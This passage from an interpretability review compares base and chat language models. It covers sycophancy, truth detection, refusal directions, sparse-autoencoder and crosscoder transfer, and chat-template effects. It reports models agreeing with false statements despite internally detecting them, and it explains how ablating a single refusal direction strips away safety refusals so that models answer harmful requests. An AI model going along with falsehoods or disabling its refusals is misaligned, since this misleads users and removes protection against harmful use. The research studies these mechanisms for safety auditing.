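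Pandey (2026) reports a more hopeful result in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In twelve open models, a small set of attention heads signalled that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged it in isolation and when a user pressed it to agree. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy almost unchanged. These heads might provide a better warning signal than an ordinary truth probe, and researchers could test them on Ying and colleagues' examples.

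We still could not tell from the attention heads how often an assistant agrees with false statements. Sycophancy fell tenfold when Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, but Pandey found the same heads in both versions.

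## Refusal of harmful requests: where the studies disagree

Developers deliberately train assistants to refuse harmful requests, whereas they don't intend them to agree with false statements. Researchers have found that some base models also refuse harmful requests without this training. The studies appear to disagree about whether chat models refuse by the same mechanism.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

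Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They defined each model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They ablated this direction to test whether the model needs it to refuse, and added it to test whether it is enough to cause a refusal.

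The direction passed both tests in all 13 models. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer when the direction was ablated, and they refused harmless requests when it was added. For example, one version of Gemma declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The system prompt could greatly change the effect of removing the direction. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of one set of requests when it had its default system prompt, and to 79.9% when it did not. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. So even in the chat model, the direction's effect on refusal can depend on the rest of the input.

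The direction may also represent both whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless prompts can't separate the two. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each. Some prompts stopped a model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful.

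Arditi and colleagues report that harmful prompts also activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models, but a base model could recognise harm without having learned to refuse.

### Base models that refuse

Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Du and colleagues later extended this work.

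Kissane and colleagues then tested backward transfer, using something from the chat model in the base model. Adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base models refuse more often. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. They concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release, so its training data contained few if any ChatGPT-style refusals. It still refused about half the requests, but often by claiming it didn't understand or couldn't help. Ablating the direction didn't stop these refusals. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablating Vicuna's own direction worked, but ablating the base model's direction didn't. The circuit for tracking objects in boxes, described earlier, did carry over from LLaMA-7B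 to Vicuna, so one mechanism can transfer between two models even when another doesn't.

Pythia 12B, whose training data also predate ChatGPT, refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt just labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused 100%, although the refusals were often claims of inability. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model, since a refusal is a plausible way to continue a text about a polite assistant.

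The scoring adds to the uncertainty. These studies count a reply as a refusal if it starts with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". The list that Du and colleagues used includes "I don't", so it would also count a base model's "I don't know how" as a refusal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that a similar list agreed with a trained classifier on 97 to 99% of replies, but their models had already been through post-training. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such phrases are less reliable for reasoning models. Keyword scores are probably adequate for ordinary chat models and least trustworthy for base models, whose refusal rates are central to this dispute.

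### From the base model to the chat model

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer, or using the base model's direction in the chat model. They included the Qwen and Gemma pairs from the earlier study, Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's chat version, and a Tulu 3 version of Llama that another developer had trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only. The table shows how often each post-trained model refused.

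| Model | Requests and test | No change | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Meta's chat model | Harmful, ablate | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| | Harmless, add | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama, Tulu SFT | Harmful, ablate | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| | Harmless, add | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Harmful, ablate | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | Harmless, add | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Harmful, ablate | 85% | 4% | 13% |
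| | Harmless, add | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The researchers' conclusion that forward transfer is limited is fair for Gemma and Meta's Llama, but less so for Qwen. Ablating the base model's direction in Qwen's chat model cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as ablating the chat model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction worked much less well.

The two studies used the same pair of Gemma models, and their results are compatible. The chat model's direction affects refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues had already seen base-to-chat transfer fail between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from treating chat-to-base and base-to-chat transfer as the same test.

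### Why a direction might transfer only one way

The method of finding the direction may explain part of this asymmetry. Suppose that a harmful prompt shifts the activations by a vector h when the model recognises the harm, and by a further vector r when it is about to refuse. If the model refuses a share q of harmful prompts, the difference between the two averages is

d = h + q·r

Llama's base model refused 21% of harmful requests and Meta's chat model refused 98%, so the direction d would be h + 0.21r in the base model and h + 0.98r in the chat model, where h represents harmfulness and r represents refusal. Adding the base model's direction would push the chat model only about a fifth as far towards refusal as adding the chat model's own direction. If h and r have equal length and are at right angles, ablating the base model's direction would leave about three quarters of the chat model's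 refusal component in place. The chat model's direction contains much more of r, so it could still work in a base model that has some version of r.

This dilution can't be the whole explanation. Under the same assumptions, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.84, but Du and colleagues found a very low similarity in Llama. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because they gave the base model a plain-text template and took its direction from a different position.

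It is also unclear whether the direction found in Llama's base model is the mechanism behind that model's refusals, since ablating it reduced them only from 21% to 17%. If the direction hardly explains refusals in the base model, its failure in the chat model is weak evidence that post-training changed how refusal works. Gemma provides better evidence of a change, because adding the base model's direction did make the base model refuse more often.

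A cleaner experiment would use only harmful prompts and subtract the average for those the base model answered from the average for those it refused. This would remove most of h. Researchers would need many prompts and would have to exclude refusals in which the model only says it doesn't understand.

Adding the base model's direction raised the Tulu model's refusals of harmless requests to 85%, compared with 8% for Meta's chat model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model prone to refuse and that Meta's preference training may have reduced this tendency. But the Tulu model is not an earlier stage of Meta's model, and the two developers used different data, so we can't tell from this comparison which training stage made the difference.

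The Tulu direction also worked quite well in Meta's model. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests to 98%, and ablating it cut refusals of harmful ones to 36%. Neither model descends from the other, so both developers' training must have produced similar directions, either because they used similar examples of refusals or because the shared base model makes a certain solution more likely.

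### Following refusal through post-training

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) avoids mixing models from different developers by testing five successive checkpoints of one small model, OLMo-2-1B. The base model refused hardly any of 60 harmful requests, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them. Ablating the refusal direction had a clear effect after SFT and a larger one after preference training. From SFT onwards, the direction was closely aligned with the final model's.

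Ablation also made almost no difference in the base model, but that model seldom refuses, so there were few refusals to remove. Adding the final model's direction to the base model would better test whether the base model can use it.

Labunets also offers an explanation of why one direction has so much control. When a developer trains a model to begin a refusal with the token t, the gradient of the loss at the final layer is

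g = −w_t + Wp

Here w_t is the output vector for that token, W holds the output vectors of all tokens, and p is the model's current prediction. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same token, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", most of the gradients share the term −w_t. Training then pushes the activations on many harmful prompts in a similar direction.

Stable rank measures roughly how many directions the training targets are spread over. For the first tokens of refusals, it equals 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that begin with the most common token. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if refusals are spread evenly over 16 first tokens, it is 16.

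To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. At similar refusal rates, ablating one direction had less effect after training on more varied openings. In this model, at least, the single direction seems to come partly from how developers write refusals, which nobody could have learned by studying the base model alone.

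Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on written reasoning about whether a request is harmful, and a form of preference training. In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The direction produced by SFT on reasoning differed most from the others.

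Refusal behaviour also varied widely among three models trained from the same Llama base model. The base model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of one set of harmful prompts. The figure was 34.3% after ordinary SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasoning, and 1.2% after preference training. The preference run used a different selection of prompts, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

Transferring a refusal direction seems to be easier once a model has learned to refuse. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes a refusal direction from Llama-2-7b-chat and uses it in a copy of that model fine-tuned on medical text. This reduced the score for one automated attack from 31 to 4. The paper calls the original chat model the "base model", so a reader could easily mistake the result for evidence about pretraining.

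### Several directions, similar effects

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found 11 directions in chat models, for cases ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

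Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at similar rates. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. Some produced warnings about harm, and others complaints that the request was unclear. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace this pattern to a shared core of refusal features and others specific to a topic or style.

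Ablating directions gave less uniform results than adding them. In Qwen, ablating single directions stopped between 1% and 74% of refusals in a mixed set, while ablating a direction built from all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 87%. Adding a direction can therefore make refusal look simpler than removing one does.

A low cosine similarity between the base and chat models' directions is poor evidence that the models use different mechanisms, because two very different directions can have nearly the same effect. The comparison also depends on the strength of the intervention. Joad and colleagues increased it until the models refused at least 90% of harmful requests, whereas Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. The base model's direction might have worked better in Meta's chat model at a higher strength, although a very strong intervention would reveal little about how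 the model normally refuses.

### Refusals in the pretraining data

The differences between Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1 may come from assistant text in pretraining. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and the developers of Qwen2, the next Qwen generation, say they included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 had similar data, that could explain why ablating the base model's direction removes most of the chat model's refusals. But the three models also differ in size and general ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

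Some developers now deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to pretraining text cut a base model's rate of unsafe completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second version. If such a base model refuses a request, it may not have learned to do so from ordinary text.

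Safety text in pretraining can also have effects that appear only later. Lu and colleagues trained copies of the same partly trained OLMo-2-1B checkpoint on a further 500 million tokens of different text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused about equally often.

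The researchers then gave both copies the same preference training on general helpfulness. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy but by 24 in the safety-text copy. The safety text had this effect only when it came last in pretraining. The effect nearly vanished when this final stretch was a very small fraction of pretraining, so it may be negligible in a model trained on trillions of tokens unless the developer uses far more safety text.

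### What "already in the base model" can mean

The claim that refusal is already in the base model is reasonable for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base model refuses harmful requests, and the chat model's refusal direction affects those refusals. Ablating the base model's refusal direction in the chat model removes most of the chat model's refusals, although adding it has a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the base model's direction explains little of the chat model's refusal, and in Llama-3.1-8B it explains almost none. The base version of OLMo-2-1B hardly refuses at all. A developer would have to test any other model before making this claim about it.

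Even where the claim is true, a developer can't infer from it how often the assistant will refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a released chat model, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Refusal that originates in pretraining also may not last. In the OLMo experiment, preference training for helpfulness removed many refusals even after pretraining on safety text.

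The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that base models already represent some requests as harmful. This could help a developer build a monitor for harmful requests, particularly if the representation remains when a prompt stops the assistant from refusing. The developer would still need to test the monitor on the chat model, using prompts that had produced harmful answers.

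## Comparing the internal features of base and chat models

In each of the studies of truth, agreement and refusal, researchers started with one behaviour and looked for its mechanism. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can compare the models more broadly by testing whether a dictionary of features learned from a base model also describes the chat model. If it does, they can reuse labels and tools made for the base model, which would save outsiders a lot of work and could help developers who use such dictionaries in their audits.

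### Moving a dictionary between models

The transfer test has three steps:

1. Researchers train an SAE on the base model's activations at one layer.
2. They run the chat model on some text and replace its activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them.
3. They let the remaining layers process the reconstruction, and measure how much worse the chat model becomes at predicting the next token.

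They usually report the result as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the chat model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when the researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when they replace the activations with zeros. They also report the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

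In 2024, Kissane and colleagues, who also studied refusal in base models, ran this test on three pairs of models. For Mistral-7B, they used text from the Pile to train one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, each with about 131,000 features. They then applied both to the chat model.

| Result on Mistral-7B's chat model | Base dictionary | Chat dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.85% | 99.01% |
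| Loss with the reconstruction (normally 1.70) | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Variance explained | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Average number of active features per token | 126 | 101 |

The base dictionary recovers almost as much of the loss as the chat model's own dictionary, but it explains clearly less of the variance, even though it uses more features per token. Loss recovered is also a very lenient measure. Its baseline replaces the activations with zeros, which practically destroys the model and raises its loss to 10.37, so any reconstruction that keeps the loss below about 2.57 scores over 90%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic.

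The leniency of the loss-recovered measure matters more for the assistant's own replies. When the researchers tested the dictionaries on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary still recovered 97.4% of the loss, but the loss tripled from 0.16 to 0.49. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave each token of its reply fell from 85% to 61%. With the chat dictionary it fell to 63%, so most of the damage came from using an SAE at all, and little came from transferring one from the base model.

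The base dictionary poorly reconstructs the fewer than 1% of tokens that have extremely large activations, so the results above exclude them. These tokens are mostly the marker at the start of a text and, in Mistral, newlines. With them included, the variance the dictionary explains in Mistral's chat model falls to 32%. Training the dictionary further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations raised this to 65%, while training a chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

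The other failure was Gemma v1 2B. Its base dictionary recovered only 25% of the loss in the chat model, and its reconstructions were further from the real activations than a constant average. Kissane and colleagues point out that the weights of this base and chat pair differ unusually much. Comparing weights is therefore an easy first check before reusing a dictionary, although only one failed pair supports the idea that large weight differences explain the failure.

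### How a rare feature disappears in the average

Even a nearly perfect score can hide the loss of a feature that matters for safety. Suppose the chat model needs a certain feature on one token in 100,000, where it begins to refuse a dangerous request, and the base dictionary lacks that feature. With the feature, the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 90%. Without it, the probability is 0.6%. The loss on that token rises by

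ln(0.90 / 0.006) ≈ 5

This is a very large increase for one token, but it adds only 5/100,000 = 0.00005 to the average loss. Mistral's loss with the base dictionary would rise from 1.80 to 1.80005, and the loss recovered would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

If replies are 100 tokens long, one reply in 1,000 contains such a token. Over a million replies, the number of dangerous requests the model starts to refuse would fall from 900 to six. Variance explained has the same weakness because it is also an average over all tokens.

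Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the behaviour they care about. They could replace the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction of them while the model answers harmful requests or responds to false statements, and count how often the answer changes. Kissane and colleagues' test was a reasonable way to find out whether the two models' activations are broadly similar, but it can't support a claim about any particular safety behaviour.

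### Feature drift

A dictionary could also transfer well even if the chat model uses the dictionary's features in new ways. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this usually happens, and that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and how strongly, while adding few new ones.

One study trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. It varied the text and the weights separately to measure the effect of each. In the base model, switching from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2 to 3%, so the kind of text mattered more than post-training did. The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models, and the real gap may be larger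 because the chat dictionaries had only a quarter as much training data.

Qwen2.5 showed almost no loss from transfer. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, the result is only weak evidence of how post-training changes a model that starts from ordinary text.

To test for drift, they ran the base and chat models on identical web text and kept only the tokens on which the two models' activations differed substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.9). These were about 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then calculated two ratios:

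explained ratio = (error of the SAE's reconstruction of h_chat) / (squared distance between h_chat and h_base)

intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in either)

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A ratio below 1 means the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation was, so the dictionary captured some of what had changed. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation uses 100 features, so the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them on the same token.

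This is decent evidence that the models use the same set of features differently, but it lacks a control. Any large enough change in an SAE's input may activate different features, even if the change is meaningless. The researchers could add random noise to the base model's activations, matching the size of the change from fine-tuning, and count how many of the 100 features stay active. If about as many stayed active as in the chat model, the low overlap would be little evidence about the effects of fine-tuning.

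Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. They looked for the dictionary features that activated more on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The top 64 features in each list had only five in common. They then combined each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested the resulting directions in the chat model.

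| Features chosen by watching | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Share of harmful requests answered safely after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Ablating the direction built from the chat model's list was about as effective as ablating the true refusal direction. All 64 features on that list came from the base model's dictionary, so the dictionary already contained features that could control refusal, but having it was not enough to identify them. A researcher who watched only the base model would have picked almost entirely different features, and ablating the direction built from those would have had little effect on the assistant's refusals.

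The claim that refusal needs no new features is less secure. The better of the two combinations left about 74% of the refusal direction unexplained, measured by squared error. The researchers trained the dictionary only on pretraining text, and such dictionaries can lack refusal features, so the unexplained part could exist in the base model but be missing from the dictionary. Alternatively, post-training could have created it.

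### One dictionary for two models

Anthropic researchers introduced a tool in 2024 that looks for such differences directly. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It gives every feature one strength, aᵢ, which both models share, but a separate direction in each model:

h_base ≈ b_base + a₁d₁_base + a₂d₂_base + …

h_chat ≈ b_chat + a₁d₁_chat + a₂d₂_chat + …

A feature that helps to describe both models should have a direction of substantial length in each. If only the chat model uses the feature, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero, and researchers can label the feature chat-only. This seems like a simple way to list what post-training added.

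Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most entries on such a list can be false. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models. The original design keeps the number of active features low by charging a penalty for each one:

penalty = aᵢ · (length of dᵢ_base + length of dᵢ_chat)

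This penalty can mislead researchers in two ways. When a feature is present in both models but contributes less in the base model, describing it there may increase the penalty more than it reduces the error. If so, training sets the feature's base direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

Splitting a shared feature in two also leaves the penalty unchanged. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in each model adds aᵢ · (1 + 1) to the penalty. One base-only feature and one chat-only feature, each with length 1 and the same strength, add the same amount, aᵢ + aᵢ. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so a feature that both models use can show up as two features that each seem to belong to only one model. The researchers call this latent decoupling.

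To check each supposed chat-only feature, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Many of the features had ratios well above 0.

The correction was to drop the penalty and use a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, an average of 100 per token in this study. This design does not penalize a direction's length, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the limited places instead of one. The number of features classed as chat-only fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 passed the check. Crosscoders for two Llama models had the same problem with the original design and showed the same improvement with BatchTopK.

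The 134 features aren't a full count of what post-training changed. The corrected method favours shared features. For example, it selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in both models, for a total of 1.2, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues found more truly chat-specific features among the 3,176 in the corrected crosscoder that leaned most towards the chat model than among the original 3,176.

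### The chat-specific features that survived

Many of the surviving features concern things that matter in a conversation but rarely on a web page. Some respond to personal questions, especially about Gemma itself, and others to requests for a summary, questions that leave out necessary information, or questions about events the model can't know about. Several relate to refusal. The table shows how strongly four of these features responded to four messages. Values are comparable only within a row.

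| Feature | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Stereotypes | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

A fifth feature activates after the model has refused. Steering confirmed that some of these features affect the model's behavior. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions feature to the question "How do I make cheese?", the chat model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes feature, added at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases, it then discussed cheese-making anyway. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found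 that adding different refusal directions mainly changed how the model refused.

Two other features detect false information from the user, so they are directly relevant to whether an assistant agrees with a user who says Sydney is the capital of Australia. One responds mainly to the user's message, while the other responds more strongly at the chat template's markers. But Pandey's work on attention heads showed that a model can detect a false statement without correcting it.

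It is also unclear whether these features are new. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that now activates in different places. Du and colleagues found a truth direction in base models, so the false-information features could be partly inherited. The original crosscoder provides some evidence for this kind of reuse. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction as a base-only one, and about 60% of these pairs activated mostly on different text. In that 60%, the two models seem to represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

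The crosscoder results are compatible with feature drift, since "chat-only" may just mean that the feature's pattern of activation is specific to the chat model. To find out whether the feature itself is new, researchers could search a large body of text for passages that activate the same direction in the base model, and check whether those passages share the feature's meaning.

### What crosscoders leave out

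Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour their crosscoder captured. They put the base model's activations into the middle of the chat model, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's usual ones. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the two models to the base activations reduced this distance by 59% over whole replies, and by 78% over nine tokens near the start.

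For comparison, they added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to describe. This closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's description did over whole replies, but much less near the start. The crosscoder is therefore better at explaining how a reply begins, which helps with refusals, than what follows. An auditor looking for a flaw deep in a long piece of code would have less reason to rely on it.

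Some of the same researchers later trained an SAE directly on the difference between the chat and base activations, and its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap. This is a clear improvement, but the figure is again an average over ordinary conversations, so a rare dangerous behaviour could still fall within the remaining 12%.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can sometimes find out what a model was trained on without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

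δⱼ = mean of (h_fine-tuned − h_original) at token j

They then translated δⱼ into the words it made most likely and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and the words for its δⱼ included "culinary". When the researchers steered this model with δⱼ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it responded with text about baking.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers and could ask the models five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, an agent that could ask 50 questions identified it for 39%.

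Ordinary chat training left almost no readable traces. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, and in general found no clear difference from their baselines. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", that appeared at a single position in Qwen. Nobody outside Qwen's developer can tell whether these phrases were common in its training data. The researchers may have missed subtle traces because they had to use another developer's chat data as a stand-in. Even so, the contrast with narrow fine-tuning is large. When they compared base models directly with narrowly fine-tuned chat models, the agent still identified the narrow subject about as well, despite all the chat training in between.

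The likely cause is that every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, but two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces, and adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them substantially. In one Llama model, though, this also made the model learn the false facts less well.

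Safety researchers often test their tools on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what the tools should find. This study suggests that such tests are too easy. A tool that can detect from five tokens of web text that a model was fine-tuned on cake baking may find nothing useful in a commercial assistant, whose training covers thousands of subjects.

A weaker trace also doesn't mean safer behaviour. The researchers retrained models on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, this time mixed with unrelated conversations. The traces became weaker and the agent's descriptions less accurate, but the models gave misaligned answers nearly as often as before.

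## Experiments with the chat template and system prompt

Chen and colleagues compared sycophancy in a base model and its chat version, which differed in both weights and prompt format. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by testing the same weights with and without the chat template.

The chat template can change a model's output even on tasks that have little to do with being an assistant. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), six models each answered 200 mathematics questions with and without their chat templates, and all six were less accurate with the templates. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that when 14 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while answers without it also included mirrors, architects, currencies and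 shadows.

### Separating the weights from the format

The full experiment has four conditions:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | B₀ | B₁ |
| Chat weights | C₀ | C₁ |

Each symbol stands for how often a behaviour occurs in that condition. C₀ − B₀ is the effect of post-training when both models read plain text, and C₁ − C₀ is the effect of the template on the chat model. Many comparisons of base and chat models report only C₁ − B₀, which is the sum of these two effects. If the effects have opposite signs, their sum can be small even when both are large.

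B₁ shows whether the template has its effect only after post-training:

interaction = (C₁ − C₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If the interaction were zero, the template would change the base model's behaviour as much as the chat model's. The template would then work like any other text that suggests a conversation with an AI, and researchers could study its effect in the base model. If the template changed only the chat model's behaviour, the effect would come from post-training that tied the behaviour to the template's markers, and a study of the base model would miss it.

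### How models describe themselves

Chat models often answer questions about themselves with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested whether these disclaimers depend on the template, using three of the four conditions and eight pairs of base and chat models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered ten prompts that invited it to describe itself, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.8 marked which replies contained a disclaimer and which used an "experiential voice", with claims such as "I feel" or "I wonder". A person also marked 87 of the replies and agreed with Claude on every disclaimer.

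| Share of replies with | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| The experiential voice | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

In all eight chat models, the chat template made disclaimers more common and the experiential voice less common. Disclaimers rose by 41 points between the first and last columns, with 24 points coming from the change of weights and 17 from the template.

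On plain text, post-training made claims in the experiential voice nearly three times as common, and the template then removed almost all of them. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would see a fall from 5.5% to 1% and wrongly conclude that post-training had slightly suppressed such claims.

Maczan didn't give the base models the template, so it is unclear whether the template's 17-point effect on disclaimers depends on post-training. Ten prompts are also a small sample of the ways people ask a model about itself.

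### Steering in place of the template

Maczan then found a disclaimer direction at a middle layer of three of the chat models, again by taking the difference between two averages. The table shows the share of replies that contained a disclaimer when Maczan added or subtracted this direction.

| Chat model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
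|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

On plain text, adding the direction raised the rate of disclaimers to about the template's level in Llama and Gemma, and above it in Qwen. Maczan concludes that the template acts inside the model like a fixed vector added to the activations. But the close match depends on the steering strength, which Maczan chose by trying several values. At half that strength, the direction had almost no effect, and at one and a half times the strength, 15% of the replies were broken text. The experiment shows that the direction can produce as many disclaimers as the template does. To show that the template works this way, researchers would have to measure how far it moves the activations along the direction.

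The control for Qwen also failed. Adding a random vector of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points. Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered the rate by only 10 points, so only the increase from adding the direction is informative in Qwen.

Steering also reproduced only half of the template's effect. The experiential voice had a largely separate direction, and subtracting the disclaimer direction mostly didn't bring that voice back. The template therefore seems to change at least two things inside the model.

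In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Strengthening the feature reduced the rate of disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4%, although its label suggests the rate should have risen. The model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation, though most of these replies soon became repetitive. In Gemma 2 2B, weakening a similar feature produced fluent replies in which the model called itself "we". A direction that controls disclaimers at one strength may have a quite different effect at another, so a developer would need to test a range of strengths before using it as a control.

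### A base model that cannot read the template

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also wanted to know whether the chat model's tendency to use philosophical language came from post-training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when they gave it prompts in the chat template. This was probably because the template's special markers were rare or absent in its pretraining text, so it had never learned what should follow them.

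The researchers had to give the base model plain questions and the chat model questions formatted with a chat template. The word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's replies and 34% of the chat model's, while "experience" appeared in 15% and 35%. The researchers say this fits the idea that post-training strengthened an existing tendency, but acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the change in format.

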